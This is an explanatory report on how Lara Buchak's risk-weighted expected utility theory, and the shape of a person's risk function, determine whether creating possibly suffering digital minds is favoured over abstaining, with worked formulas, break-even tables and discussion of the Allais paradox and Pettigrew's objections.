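# How the risk function determines risk-weighted verdicts on creating digital minds

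## The choice about digital minds and the rule of risk-weighted expected utility

A digital mind is a computer-based system that has experiences. Anyone who thinks such systems are possible has to ask whether to build them, because they could flourish or suffer. One way to answer this is to treat it as a choice under risk. Creating digital minds would probably go well but might go terribly, while creating none (*abstaining*) avoids both outcomes. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, has more than one rule for comparing such a gamble with a safe option.

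On the orthodox view, a rational person maximises expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a more permissive rule, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), under which a person may give the worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. Her *risk function*, which expresses her attitude to risk, determines how much more. Two people who agree on every probability and value can therefore still disagree about whether to create digital minds, because their risk functions differ.

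### The gamble

The stakes could be very large. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) lists several ways in which digital minds might get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. Software can be copied quickly wherever there is hardware to run it, so a population could multiply within a fraction of a human lifetime. Digital minds might also need little energy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, or 120 times as much life. Such minds might also think thousands of times faster than humans, perhaps millions. Greater speed would require more hardware, roughly in proportion at first, but a mind could then live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

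Shulman and Bostrom are mainly interested in the good that a large population of fast copies could produce, but such a population would multiply misery just as much. Digital minds could also feel pleasures and pains more intense than any human's. The two suggest that evolution may have made human pains sharper than human pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an organism's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or sex act has as much at stake per second. Engineers could avoid that asymmetry by building minds whose pleasures are as strong as the worst torments, and Shulman and Bostrom add that bliss or misery more completely outside human experience might be possible. So human experience is a poor guide to how bad the bad outcome would be relative to the good one, and a model has to leave that ratio open.

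In the simplest model, creating digital minds has two possible outcomes. Either they flourish, which is worth *B*, or they suffer, which is worth −*S*. The probability of suffering is *q*, and the probability of flourishing is 1 − *q*. Abstaining is worth 0 for certain. The *severity ratio*, *S*/*B*, measures how bad the suffering outcome is relative to how good the flourishing outcome is. The model is crude, since a real future might mix joy and suffering and would have to enter as a single net value. Setting the value of abstaining at 0 is harmless, because adding the same constant to all three values changes neither the differences between them nor the verdict under either rule.

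### How the rule works

Suppose flourishing is worth 1 unit, suffering is worth −60, and the probability of suffering is one in a hundred. The expected utility of creating the digital minds is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 60 = 0.39. This is more than 0, so someone who maximises expected utility creates them. (Here and below, worked figures without a named source are calculated from the formulas for this report, not taken from published results.)

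We can also get 0.39 by starting from the worst outcome of creating, −60, and adding the possible improvement weighted by its probability. Flourishing is 61 units better than suffering and has a probability of 0.99, so the total is −60 + 0.99 × 61 = 0.39.

Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs* (2014), keeps this bottom-up form but weights the improvement by *r*(0.99) instead of by its probability, 0.99. Here *r* is the risk function, a function from probabilities to weights. She requires that *r*(0) = 0, that *r*(1) = 1, and that *r* never falls as the probability rises. For example, *r*(*p*) = *p*² meets these conditions and gives the improvement a weight of 0.9801. The value of creating is then −60 + 0.9801 × 61, or about −0.21. This is below 0, so a person with this risk function abstains, although she accepts the same probabilities and values as the person who creates.

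With more than two outcomes the procedure repeats. Rank the outcomes from worst to best by utility, $u_1 \le u_2 \le \dots \le u_n$, and let $P_i$ be the probability of getting at least $u_i$. Start with $u_1$, then climb one step at a time, and weight each step by *r* of the probability of getting at least that far:

$$REU = u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r(P_i)\,(u_i - u_{i-1})$$

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. Rearranging the terms gives an equivalent form in which each outcome has a weight of its own (with $P_{n+1} = 0$):

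$$REU = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[r(P_i) - r(P_{i+1})\right] u_i$$

An outcome's weight is thus *r* of the chance of doing at least that well, minus *r* of the chance of doing strictly better. The weights always add up to 1. For digital minds there are only two of them. Flourishing gets *r*(1 − *q*), and suffering gets what is left over, 1 − *r*(1 − *q*), which is the *weight on the worst outcome*. In the example that weight is 0.0199, about double the actual probability of 0.01. The value of creating is therefore

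$$REU(\text{create}) = r(1-q)\,B - \left[1 - r(1-q)\right] S$$

and the rule favours abstaining whenever this is negative.

A longer example shows how the rule weights intermediate outcomes. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2017) describes someone choosing between a dull, stable job with utility 4 and a risky start-up that might fail or succeed to varying degrees. The table gives Buchak's numbers for the start-up, along with the weights that *r*(*p*) = *p*² produces.

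| Start-up turns out | Utility | Probability | Probability of doing at least this well | Weight when r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a failure | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.3600 |
| moderately successful | 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.5500 |
| very successful | 6 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.0899 |
| amazingly successful | 7 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The start-up has an expected utility of 4.01, slightly above the stable job's. Its REU with the squared risk function is 3.10, well below the stable job's. The squared function shifts weight away from the two best outcomes, mostly to failure and a little to moderate success. An outcome's weight depends on its rank as well as its probability, so the same outcome with the same probability could have a different weight in another gamble.

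### Convex functions and the worst of several draws

Buchak calls a person *risk-avoidant* if her risk function is convex, meaning that it curves upward. A convex function that runs from 0 at *p* = 0 to 1 at *p* = 1 never rises above the straight line between those points, so *r*(*p*) is at most *p*. Every improvement on the worst outcome then counts for no more than its probability, and typically less, and the difference goes to the worst outcome. A concave function does the reverse. The square root turns a probability of 0.5 into a weight of about 0.71, and Buchak calls people with such functions risk-inclined. (The two words are easy to swap. Briggs (2015), in a review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, attaches "concave" to the risk-averse and "convex" to the risk-seeking, which contradicts Buchak's definitions and the arithmetic.)

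Under a convex risk function, the same increase in probability also adds more weight the likelier the outcome already is. With *p*², raising the chance of a prize from 10% to 11% adds 0.0021 to its weight, while raising it from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199, more than nine times as much. Buchak describes this as risk-averse people preferring to "get to certainty".

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives an example that doesn't involve money. Sheila is a birdwatcher, and each new species gives her exactly as much pleasure as the last. At one reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and she thinks the chances are even. The gamble has the higher expected utility, 50 to 49, yet it seems quite reasonable for her to take the 49. Under REU the gamble is worth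 100 × *r*(0.5), so she chooses the first reserve whenever *r*(0.5) is below 0.49. If her risk function is a power function, *r*(*p*) = *p*ᵏ, that happens once *k* exceeds about 1.03, so slight risk aversion is enough. With *k* = 2 the gamble is worth only 25 species.

When *k* is a whole number, REU with *p*ᵏ equals the expected value of the worst of *k* independent draws from the gamble. With two draws, the chance that both reach at least some level is the square of the chance that one does, which is the weight *p*² gives to reaching that level. Sheila's gamble gets 25 because she sees 100 species on both of two imaginary trips one time in four, and otherwise the worse trip yields nothing. The identity is familiar in economics. *Risk Apportionment* (2017) uses it within Yaari's dual theory, which also weights probabilities by a function, and calls the expected minimum of *m* independent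 draws the *m*th "dual moment" of a lottery.

Someone who uses *p*² evaluates creating digital minds as if the future would run twice and only the worse run would count. When *q* is 0.01, suffering therefore gets a weight of 0.0199, the chance that at least one of the two runs ends in suffering. With *k* = 10, the weight is about 0.096. The runs are imaginary, and values of *k* such as 1.5 don't correspond to any number of runs. Giving suffering this larger weight doesn't mean believing that it is more likely than one in a hundred. Buchak insists that the risk function is neither a belief nor a desire, and that a risk-avoidant person can be perfectly well calibrated. As *k* grows without limit, the weight on the worst outcome approaches 1 if its probability is above zero. The limit is *maximin*, the rule that ranks options only by their worst possible outcome. A maximin chooser would abstain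 for any *q* above zero.

### Why anyone accepts it

Economists worked out the mathematics before Buchak. John Quiggin's anticipated utility of 1982, a "rank-dependent" theory, already weighted outcomes by rank as well as probability. Economists developed many of the departures from expected utility to describe how people actually choose, whereas Buchak makes the normative claim that people who choose this way need not be irrational. She also separates a person's probabilities from the weight that person gives them, which is unnecessary in Quiggin's theory because it takes the probabilities as given.

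Buchak begins by objecting to how expected utility theory explains caution. Suppose Alice and Bob both prefer a sure $50 to a coin-flip between $0 and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values every dollar equally but would rather guarantee himself something. Expected utility theory can represent their preferences only with a utility function that flattens out as money increases, which is right for Alice and wrong for Bob. This explanation also has implausible implications at larger stakes. Buchak cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin showing that an expected-utility maximiser who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, whatever her wealth, must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all. Almost nobody is cautious in that way. In the case of digital minds, *B* and *S* are already amounts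 of value, not dollars, so diminishing returns to money can't explain a person's hesitation, and if caution is reasonable there at all, it has to be Bob's kind.

The best-known evidence comes from a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. One can present them as a draw from a hundred tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
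| L2 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L3 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L4 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer L1 to L2, since the prize is much bigger and the odds are barely worse. Most also prefer L4 to L3, since L4 makes them rich for certain. No assignment of utilities makes both preferences maximise expected utility. If we set the utility of $0 at 0, preferring L1 requires 0.10 times the utility of $5 million to be more than 0.11 times the utility of $1 million, and preferring L4 requires it to be less.

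REU can accommodate both preferences, but only if *r*(0.11) − *r*(0.10) is smaller than 1 − *r*(0.99), so the hundredth percentage point of probability has to matter more than the eleventh. Under *p*² these differences are the 0.0021 and 0.0199 computed above. If $1 million has utility 1 and $5 million has utility 2, L1 is worth 0.02 against 0.0121 for L2, and L4 is worth 1 against 0.9901 for L3. But for someone who values money linearly, so that $5 million has utility 5, the square is not convex enough, and she prefers L3 to L4. Under *p*³ she prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3.

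Like the gamble on digital minds, Allais's L3 offers a 99% chance of doing at least as well as the safe option and a 1% chance of the worst result. REU is meant to respect the kind of consideration that draws people to L4, but whether it captures the Allais preferences is contested. In *No escape from Allais*, Thoma and Weisberg (2019) argue that REU properly applies only in a "grand world" setting, where money is not a final outcome, and that it struggles there with the usual Allais choices. Buchak summarises their objection in *Replies to Commentators*: money is really a gamble over the lives it might lead to, so a "sure" million is not a sure thing. Buchak has offered two replies, and Thoma and Weisberg find technical and philosophical problems with both. The objection has some force for digital minds too, because the certain 0 for abstaining is a similar simplification.

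### What it costs

The Allais preferences violate the *sure-thing principle*, which says that if two options have the same results in some set of circumstances, a preference between them should depend only on what happens in the others. L1 and L2 pay the same as each other on tickets 12–100, and so do L3 and L4. On the other tickets, L1 pays the same as L3, and L2 pays the same as L4. So by the principle, anyone who prefers L4 to L3 should prefer L2 to L1.

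The loss is clearest when information arrives in stages. Suppose the person with *r*(*p*) = *p*² and the utilities above, who prefers L4 to L3, learns that her ticket is between 1 and 11. L3 now offers a 10/11 chance of $5 million, worth about 1.65 to her, while L4 offers a certain utility of 1, so she switches to L3. If she learns instead that her ticket is between 12 and 100, the two options pay the same. If L3 paid one dollar more on tickets 12–100, she would prefer L3 whichever range she learned her ticket was in, but she would still prefer L4 before learning it.

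Critics have built exploitation arguments on reversals like this. In one that Briggs recounts, a bookie offers the choice, announces the news, and charges the agent to switch. In another, he charges her to keep the news from her until she has chosen. Buchak replies that the first story assumes a naive agent who never looks ahead. An agent who does look ahead will pay to avoid the news, but on Buchak's account she has not turned down a better plan, because refusing to pay and then sticking with her choice was never really open to her. Neither bookie can exploit an agent who can settle on a plan at the start and keep to it. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but paying to stay ignorant is odd for a rational person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists inconsistency over time as the most widely discussed worry about theories that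 reject the principle. Buchak grants in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that people who follow her rule have a harder time making ordinary decisions.

Pettigrew's objection is different. In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2015) he argues for orthodoxy and claims that it can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. His case for orthodoxy treats the value a person assigns to an option as an estimate of how good it will turn out to be. Buchak illustrates the argument with a fair coin, a bet of 100 on heads, a matching bet on tails, and the option of a sure 50. An expected-utility maximiser values each bet at 50, and someone with *p*² values each at 25. However the coin lands, the squared errors across all the estimates total 5,000.5 for the maximiser and 6,250.5 for the person with *p*², whose estimates as a set are therefore always further from the truth. Buchak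 points out that this does not mean that person will ever *choose* an option that is worse in every case.

The accommodation works by redescribing outcomes. In a blog post, *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), Pettigrew proposed that utilities should attach to an outcome as the result of a particular act, so that suffering after a gamble can count for more than the same suffering arriving for certain. The new utility is the old one multiplied by the ratio of the outcome's REU weight to its probability. In the digital minds example, suffering has a weight of 0.0199 and a probability of 0.01, so its utility goes from −60 to −119.4, while that of flourishing goes from 1 to 0.99. Ordinary expected utility is then 0.99 × 0.99 − 0.01 × 119.4, which is −0.21 again. The person still abstains, but she now counts as a maximiser of expected utility who assigns a lower utility to suffering when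 it results from a gamble.

Buchak objected in her book that redescription mixes means with ends, when decision theory is supposed to be about choosing means to ends. Pettigrew replies that people already care about how an outcome comes about. Someone can reasonably think a death she causes is worse than the same death caused by someone else. Buchak's later objection is more technical and harder to answer. She considers a gamble over outcomes with utilities 3, 5 and 6. Under Pettigrew's recipe with the risk function *p*², the new utilities are 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best outcome now ranks below the worst. Subtracting 5 from all the original utilities changes none of the person's preferences between gambles, yet it makes the best outcome rank highest again. If there is any fact about how she ranks these outcomes, the new utilities can't represent it.

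## When the rule says not to create: the exact condition

In the running example, flourishing is worth 1, suffering is worth −60 and has a probability of 1%, and a person whose risk function is *r*(*p*) = *p*² abstains. If suffering were worth −40 instead, creating would have an REU of about +0.18 for her, and she would create. She switches at some value between −40 and −60. We can find the exact value from the formula for REU, and the same algebra works for any risk function and any probability.

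### Deriving the condition

The worst outcome of creating is worth −*S*, and flourishing is better than that by *B* + *S*. So the bottom-up form of the rule gives

$$REU(\text{create}) = -S + r(1-q)\,(B+S)$$

Abstaining is worth 0, so it is the better option exactly when this expression is negative, which means when

$$r(1-q) < \frac{S}{B+S}$$

On a scale from 0 for suffering to 1 for flourishing, abstaining sits at *S*/(*B* + *S*), because it is *S* better than suffering and the whole range is *B* + *S*. Creating sits at *r*(1 − *q*). In the example, abstaining is at 60/61, or 0.9836. An expected-utility maximiser puts creating at 0.99, just above abstaining, and the person with *r*(*p*) = *p*² puts it at 0.9801, just below.

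We can also solve for the severity ratio. Multiplying out the condition and collecting the terms in *S* gives *r*(1 − *q*) *B* < [1 − *r*(1 − *q*)] *S*, and so abstaining wins when

$$\frac{S}{B} > \frac{r(1-q)}{1-r(1-q)}$$

The right-hand side is the *break-even severity ratio*, the weight on flourishing divided by the weight on suffering. The entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy pictures a risk function as a way of dividing concern among a person's possible future selves, with *r*(*p*) as the share that goes to the luckiest *p*-portion of them. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely futures, and digital minds flourish in 99 of them and suffer in one. The expected-utility maximiser divides her concern 99 to 1. Someone whose risk function is *p*² divides it 98.01 to 1.99, or about 49.3 to 1. She therefore abstains only if suffering is more than about 49.3 times as bad as flourishing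 is good, which is why her answer changes between −40 and −60.

Someone who is surer of the severity ratio than of the probability of suffering, *q*, can solve the condition for *q* instead. With a severity ratio of 60, an expected-utility maximiser abstains when *q* is above 1.64%, and someone with the risk function *p*² abstains when it is above 0.82%.

### The break-even ratios

The table gives the break-even severity ratio for expected utility and for two convex risk functions. A person abstains when she thinks the true ratio is higher than the entry.

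| Probability of suffering | Expected utility | r(p) = p² | r(p) = p^2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 499 | 399 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.3 | 39.3 |
| 5% | 19 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| 10% | 9 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 4 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, uses the last column's function, *p*^2.5, as an example of a fairly risk-avoidant attitude. Someone with this function gives 2.5% of the weight to the worst 1% of consequences, 12% to the worst 5%, and 82% to the worst half.

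When suffering is very unlikely, raising the probability to the power *k* divides the expected-utility entry by roughly *k*. The squared function halves 999 almost exactly. The effect is a little stronger further down the table, and at 20% the squared function divides the entry by 2.25. (This regularity belongs to power functions. Other convex functions can give very different entries in the top rows.)

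Nobody has a good estimate of which row applies. The closest evidence comes from *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad 2025), which surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise in early 2025. Of these, 52 answered a question about whether digital minds' collective welfare would be positive or negative ten years after the first one exists. Most expected it to be neutral or positive, and 20% expected it to be negative on balance. That 20% shouldn't be used for *q*, because it is the share of respondents whose overall expectation was negative, not the probability that anyone assigned to an astronomically bad future. Someone who answered "slightly positive" might still think there is one chance in four of something terrible, or one in ten thousand. The sample also probably over-represents people who think the subject matters, as Caviola and Saad acknowledge. Still, the respondents gave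 fairly mundane reasons for pessimism, such as developers neglecting welfare when they design the systems, users mistreating them, and suffering during training. None of these requires an exotic catastrophe, which is a reason to include rows as high as 10% and 20%.

### When suffering is exactly as bad as flourishing is good

The simplest severity ratio is 1. Carl Shulman gives it some support by arguing that pleasure and pain are equally energy-efficient, so that hardware optimised for misery would produce as much misery per joule as hardware optimised for bliss would produce bliss. Simon Knutsson replies that this leaves out the cost of developing the hardware and its software, and that hardware for producing pain may be cheaper or easier to build. The ratio also depends on a moral assumption about how to weigh bliss against misery. Shulman separates traditional hedonistic utilitarians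 from "negative-biased" ones by the rate at which they would trade one against the other. To get *S* = *B*, the two futures must contain equal amounts of pleasure and pain, and a unit of each must count equally.

If we grant both, the condition becomes *r*(1 − *q*) < ½. An expected-utility maximiser abstains only when suffering is more likely than not. A person with the risk function *p*² abstains when *q* is above 29.3%, and one with *p*^2.5 abstains when it is above 24.2%. The last two thresholds are substantially lower, but all three are far above the "small chance" of suffering that the digital minds gamble is supposed to involve.

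If *q* is 1%, a person with a power risk function abstains when 0.99ᵏ is less than ½, which means *k* must be greater than ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or about 68.97. A person with *k* = 69 judges creation by the worst of 69 imaginary runs of the future. The chance that at least one of 69 runs ends in suffering is just over 50%, while with 68 runs it is 49.5%.

Someone with *k* = 69 would value a coin flip between nothing and a billion units of utility at about two trillionths of a unit, and it is hard to imagine living with such an attitude. The power *k* needed to rule out creation is 693 when the probability *q* of a suffering outcome is 0.1%, 13.5 when *q* is 5%, and 3.1 when *q* is 20%.

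A higher severity ratio brings the required power down quickly. In general a person abstains when

$$k > \frac{\ln(1 + B/S)}{-\ln(1-q)}$$

With *q* still at 1%, abstention requires *k* to be above 40 when the severity ratio is 2, above 9.5 when it is 10, above 3.9 when it is 25, and above 1.97 when it is 50. At a ratio of 99, abstention requires no risk aversion. So if suffering is improbable and no worse than flourishing is good, risk functions like those in the table don't lead to abstention. To abstain, a person with such a risk function needs some reason to think the bad outcome is much worse than the good one is good.

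### The band of disagreement

Let *q* be 1% and flourishing be worth 1. The next table shows the value that people with different attitudes to risk assign to creating a digital mind, at four levels of severity. A negative number means the person abstains.

| Severity ratio | Expected utility | r(p) = p² | r(p) = p^2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 45 | 0.54 | 0.08 | −0.14 |
| 60 | 0.39 | −0.21 | −0.51 |
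| 150 | −0.51 | −2.00 | −2.75 |

A person with a convex risk function disagrees with an expected-utility maximiser only when the severity ratio is between her own break-even value and that of expected utility. For *p*² and a 1% chance of suffering, these values are 49.3 and 99. Below 49.3, the gamble is good enough that both create. Between the two values, only the expected-utility maximiser creates, and above 99 both abstain.

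When the risk function is convex, the band can't extend above the expected-utility value, because a convex function never gives flourishing more weight than its probability. A risk-inclined person's band lies above that value. If her risk function is the square root, she creates up to a severity ratio of about 198, well past the expected-utility maximiser's limit. Two risk-avoidant people can also disagree, as the row for 45 shows, but only at severity ratios between their break-even values. If someone thinks that no amount of flourishing could make up for suffering of a certain depth, her severity ratio is in effect infinite, and she abstains at any probability of such suffering above zero, whatever her attitude to risk.

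A more ordinary gamble has the same structure. An appendix to *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) considers a fair coin-flip that either loses 100 or gains 200. Its expected value is +50, but under *p*² the gain of 300 over the worst outcome gets a weight of only 0.25, so the bet is worth −100 + 75 = −25. The severity ratio is 100/200, or 0.5. At even odds the break-even ratio is 1 for expected utility and ⅓ for *p*², so this bet falls in the band where the two verdicts differ. If the possible loss were 60, the ratio would be 0.3 and both people would accept the bet. If the loss were 250, both would refuse.

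In her *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak notes that a person has the Allais preferences only if her risk function is convex and the utility of $5 million divided by the utility of $1 million falls between two values that the risk function determines, with the utility of $0 set to zero. This ratio has to be between 1.21 and 2.99 under *p*², and between about 1.33 and 30.7 under *p*³. Someone who values money linearly has a ratio of 5, so she can have the Allais preferences under *p*³ but not under *p*². For expected utility both limits are 1.1, so no ratio falls between them. As with creation, a convex risk function matters only over a limited range of values, and the range is wider for a more convex power function.

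This qualifies Buchak's claim in the climate essay that differences in attitude to risk are magnified when the worse scenarios are much worse than the others. The claim is true of how people *value* a gamble, since the gap between the expected-utility value and the REU of creating is [(1 − *q*) − *r*(1 − *q*)] × (*B* + *S*), which grows steadily with *S*. In the table, the first two columns are 0.60 apart at a ratio of 60 and 1.49 apart at 150. But at 150 the two people make the same choice. When the alternative is a certain 0, making the worst outcome worse eventually removes the disagreement about what to do.

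In Buchak's own example, the alternative is also risky. She compares an industrious policy, under which future people face a 5% chance of a climate disaster worth −10,000 and otherwise get 500, with a precautionary one, under which they face a 1% chance of the same disaster and otherwise get 0. The severity ratio is 20. If the alternative were a sure 0, even an expected-utility maximiser would reject the industrious policy, whose expected utility is −25. But the precautionary policy has an expected utility of −100, so the expected-utility maximiser prefers the industrious one. Under *p*^2.5, the industrious policy is worth about −764 and the precautionary one about −248, so the precautionary policy is preferred.

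The same could happen with digital minds. One developer or one country might abstain while others go ahead, and then abstaining would leave some probability of the suffering outcome. Call this residual probability *q*₀, and suppose that abstaining is still worth 0 if the suffering doesn't happen. Comparing the two REUs, abstaining wins when

$$\frac{S}{B} > \frac{r(1-q)}{r(1-q_0) - r(1-q)}$$

This reduces to the earlier condition when *q*₀ is 0. With Buchak's probabilities of 5% and 1%, the break-even ratio rises from 19 to 23.75 for expected utility, from 9.3 to 11.6 for *p*², and from 7.3 to 9.2 for *p*^2.5. Each is about a quarter higher because abstaining now provides less safety. The band of disagreement has moved up, so a severity ratio of 20, which was just above it, is now inside it.

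### Why the size of the stakes drops out

People often describe the stakes of creating digital minds as astronomical, and it is natural to expect that a risk-avoidant person would become more cautious as they grow. Under REU she doesn't, provided that the good and bad outcomes grow together. If we multiply *B* and *S* by any positive number *c*, then

$$-cS + r(1-q)\,(cB + cS) = c \times REU(\text{create})$$

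Multiplying the values of flourishing and suffering by the same positive number *c* also multiplies the value of creating by *c*. Its sign stays the same, and abstaining is still worth 0, so the verdict does not change. With flourishing at a trillion and suffering at minus sixty trillion, the person with *p*² values creating at about −0.21 trillion instead of −0.21, and she still abstains. Verdicts under expected utility are also unchanged by this scaling.

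This holds for all gambles under REU, including ones with many outcomes. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, shows that multiplying every utility by a positive number and adding a constant changes the REU of every gamble in the same way, so no comparison between gambles changes. He also shows that the 0 to 1 scale for decision weights is a convention, and that stretching it to any other finite interval changes no comparison. But we can't trade one kind of change for the other. According to the theorem that Buchak summarises in the *Precis*, a person's preferences fix her utilities only up to such a rescaling, but fix her risk function uniquely. The condition can use the severity ratio because it is a ratio of differences in utility, which rescaling doesn't change.

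Shulman and Bostrom describe cheap copying, low energy use and fast hardware, which help make the future of digital minds look so large. These therefore have no effect on the verdict if they multiply a happy population and a miserable one by the same factor. The verdict can change if something makes the worst experiences more intense than the best ones, or makes a miserable population larger than a happy one would have been.

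One way to misapply this result is to use total welfare for *B* and *S*, which are measured relative to abstaining. Suppose a world without digital minds would contain 10 units of welfare, a world where they flourish would contain 11, and a world where they suffer would contain −50. Dividing the totals gives a severity ratio of 50/11, or about 4.5, and at *q* = 1% everyone in the tables above would create. But creating gains 1 unit if it goes well and loses 60 if it goes badly, so the correct ratio is 60, and both of the risk-avoidant people abstain.

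The other mistake is to assume that value must grow in proportion to population. Someone might think that each additional happy mind adds less value than the one before, while each additional suffering mind is as bad as the first. Suppose the value of flourishing grows with the square root of the population, the disvalue of suffering grows in direct proportion to the population, and the severity ratio starts at 5. If the population is a hundred times as large, *B* grows tenfold and *S* a hundredfold, so the ratio becomes 50. At *q* = 1%, that is just enough for the person with *p*² to abstain, although the expected-utility maximiser still creates. If the population is ten thousand times as large, the ratio is 500 and both abstain.

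## How the shape of the risk function near certainty changes the verdict

Buchak allows a risk-avoidant person to have any convex risk function, not only a power function. Two people with different convex functions can treat every ordinary gamble in roughly the same way, yet one may accept a one-in-a-million chance of an outcome thousands of times worse than any the other would risk at those odds.

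### What convexity leaves open

For any gamble on digital minds that an expected-utility maximiser accepts, some people with convex risk functions will accept it and others will refuse. In the running example (flourishing worth 1, suffering worth −60 with probability *q* = 1%), a person with *p*^1.5 values creating at about +0.09 and creates, while a person with *p*² abstains. The risk function affects the verdict only through *r*(1 − *q*), and convexity guarantees only that this number is between 0 and 1 − *q*. So at a 1% chance of suffering, the break-even severity ratio of a risk-avoidant person could be anywhere between 0 and 99.

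We could try to narrow this down by asking how she treats a coin flip. Suppose she values a 50% chance of six units of utility, with nothing otherwise, at exactly one unit, so that *r*(½) = ⅙. Because her risk function is convex, between ½ and 1 it must lie on or between two straight lines, the upper one through (½, ⅙) and (1, 1) and the lower one through (0, 0) and (½, ⅙).

At *q* = 1%, the upper line gives a break-even ratio of 59 and the lower line gives 0.49. The lower line belongs to someone whose risk function is *p*/3 for every probability short of 1 and then jumps to 1 at certainty. She values any gamble at one third of its expected utility plus two thirds of its worst outcome, so she abstains even if suffering would be only half as bad as flourishing would be good. Easwaran takes risk functions to be continuous, which excludes the jump, but a continuous function can come arbitrarily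 close to it. At *q* = one in a million, the lower limit is 0.5 and the upper limit is 599,999. We can therefore infer very little about how someone will treat a remote catastrophe from how she treats a coin flip.

### Five functions that agree about a coin flip

The next table compares five convex functions that all pass through the point (½, ⅙). The exponents 2.585 and 0.263 are rounded values of log₂ 6 and log₂ 1.2, and *c* is 2 ln 5, or about 3.22. The last four columns give the break-even severity ratio at four probabilities of suffering.

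| Name | r(p) | Slope at certainty | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | p | 1 | 9 | 99 | 999 | 999,999 |
| Two-piece | p/3 up to ½, then ⅙ + (5/3)(p − ½) | 1.67 | 5 | 59 | 599 | 599,999 |
| Power | p^2.585 | 2.585 | 3.2 | 38 | 386 | 387,000 |
| Exponential | (e^(cp) − 1)/(e^c − 1) | 3.35 | 2.5 | 29 | 298 | 298,000 |
| Odds | p/(p + 5(1 − p)) | 5 | 1.8 | 20 | 200 | 200,000 |
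| Root | 1 − (1 − p)^0.263 | infinite | 0.83 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 37 |

The odds function is the easiest to check by hand. It divides the odds of the better outcome by five, so its break-even ratio is a fifth of the expected-utility ratio in every column (for example, 99/5 = 19.8). The root function is named for its weight on suffering, *q*^0.263, which is slightly less than the fourth root of the probability.

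When the chance of suffering is 10%, the root function's break-even ratio is 1/6 of the two-piece function's. The fraction falls to 1/25 at 1% and to about 1/16,000 at one in a million. If the severity ratio is 25 and the chance of suffering is 1%, people with the first three risk-avoidant functions in the table create digital minds, and people with the odds and root functions abstain.

How much this matters depends on which column of the table a choice falls in. Clatterbuck's *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience* uses REU with *p*² to compare spending on humans, chickens and shrimp, assuming for illustration that shrimp have a 10% chance of being sentient. She reports that her conclusions hold across a range of risk weightings. At 10%, the five functions in the table put between 17% and 55% of the weight on the worse outcome, so the weights are of the same order of magnitude. Clatterbuck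 suggests extending the work to digital minds, where the relevant chances may be much smaller or unknown.

### Slope at certainty

The figures follow from how steep the risk function is at *p* = 1. The weight on suffering is 1 − *r*(1 − *q*), which is how far the function climbs over its last stretch, of width *q*. When *q* is small, that climb is close to the width multiplied by the slope at the end. If we call the slope at certainty *s*, suffering gets a weight of about *sq*, and a person abstains when

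$$\frac{S}{B} > \frac{1}{s\,q} \quad \text{(approximately)}$$

The slope therefore multiplies the probability of a very unlikely worst outcome. With the odds function, a one-in-a-million chance of suffering counts as if it were about five in a million. The approximation can only overstate the weight on suffering, because a convex function gets steeper all the way to certainty and its average slope over the last stretch can't exceed *s*. The weight is therefore at most *sq*, and the exact break-even ratio is at least 1/(*sq*) − 1. For the power function at a 1% chance of suffering, this floor is 37.7 and the true value is 38.0.

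If the risk function has a finite slope at certainty, making suffering ten times less likely makes the break-even ratio about ten times higher. A person with such a function is more cautious than an expected-utility maximiser, but their break-even ratios differ by a roughly constant factor however small the probability becomes. The root function has no finite slope at certainty, because its graph becomes vertical there. Making suffering ten times less likely therefore divides its weight by only 1.83. Suffering with a probability of 1% gets a weight of 30%, and suffering with a probability of one in a million still gets 2.6%, more than 26,000 times its probability.

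The difference also shows in how unlikely suffering must be before a person creates a digital mind. At a severity ratio of 60, an expected-utility maximiser creates one only if the chance of suffering is below 1.64%. For the four risk-avoidant functions with finite slopes, the limit ranges from 0.33% (odds) to 0.98% (two-piece). For the root function, it is about one in six million.

A person could find the slope of her own risk function near certainty by asking what sure amount she would accept instead of a 99% chance of 100 units and a 1% chance of nothing. With the two-piece function she would accept as little as 98.3 units, and with the root function as little as 70.2. If the chance of getting nothing were one in a million, she would give up less than a thousandth of a unit to remove it with the two-piece function, and 2.6 units with the root function. Her choices about coin flips would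 not reveal this difference.

Easwaran argues that it is better to work with the slope of the risk function than with the function itself. The slope at each point determines how much an outcome at that position in the ranking contributes to the gamble's value. Buchak's central thought about means and ends is that improving any possible outcome should count in a gamble's favour, which requires that the slope not be zero over any stretch of positions.

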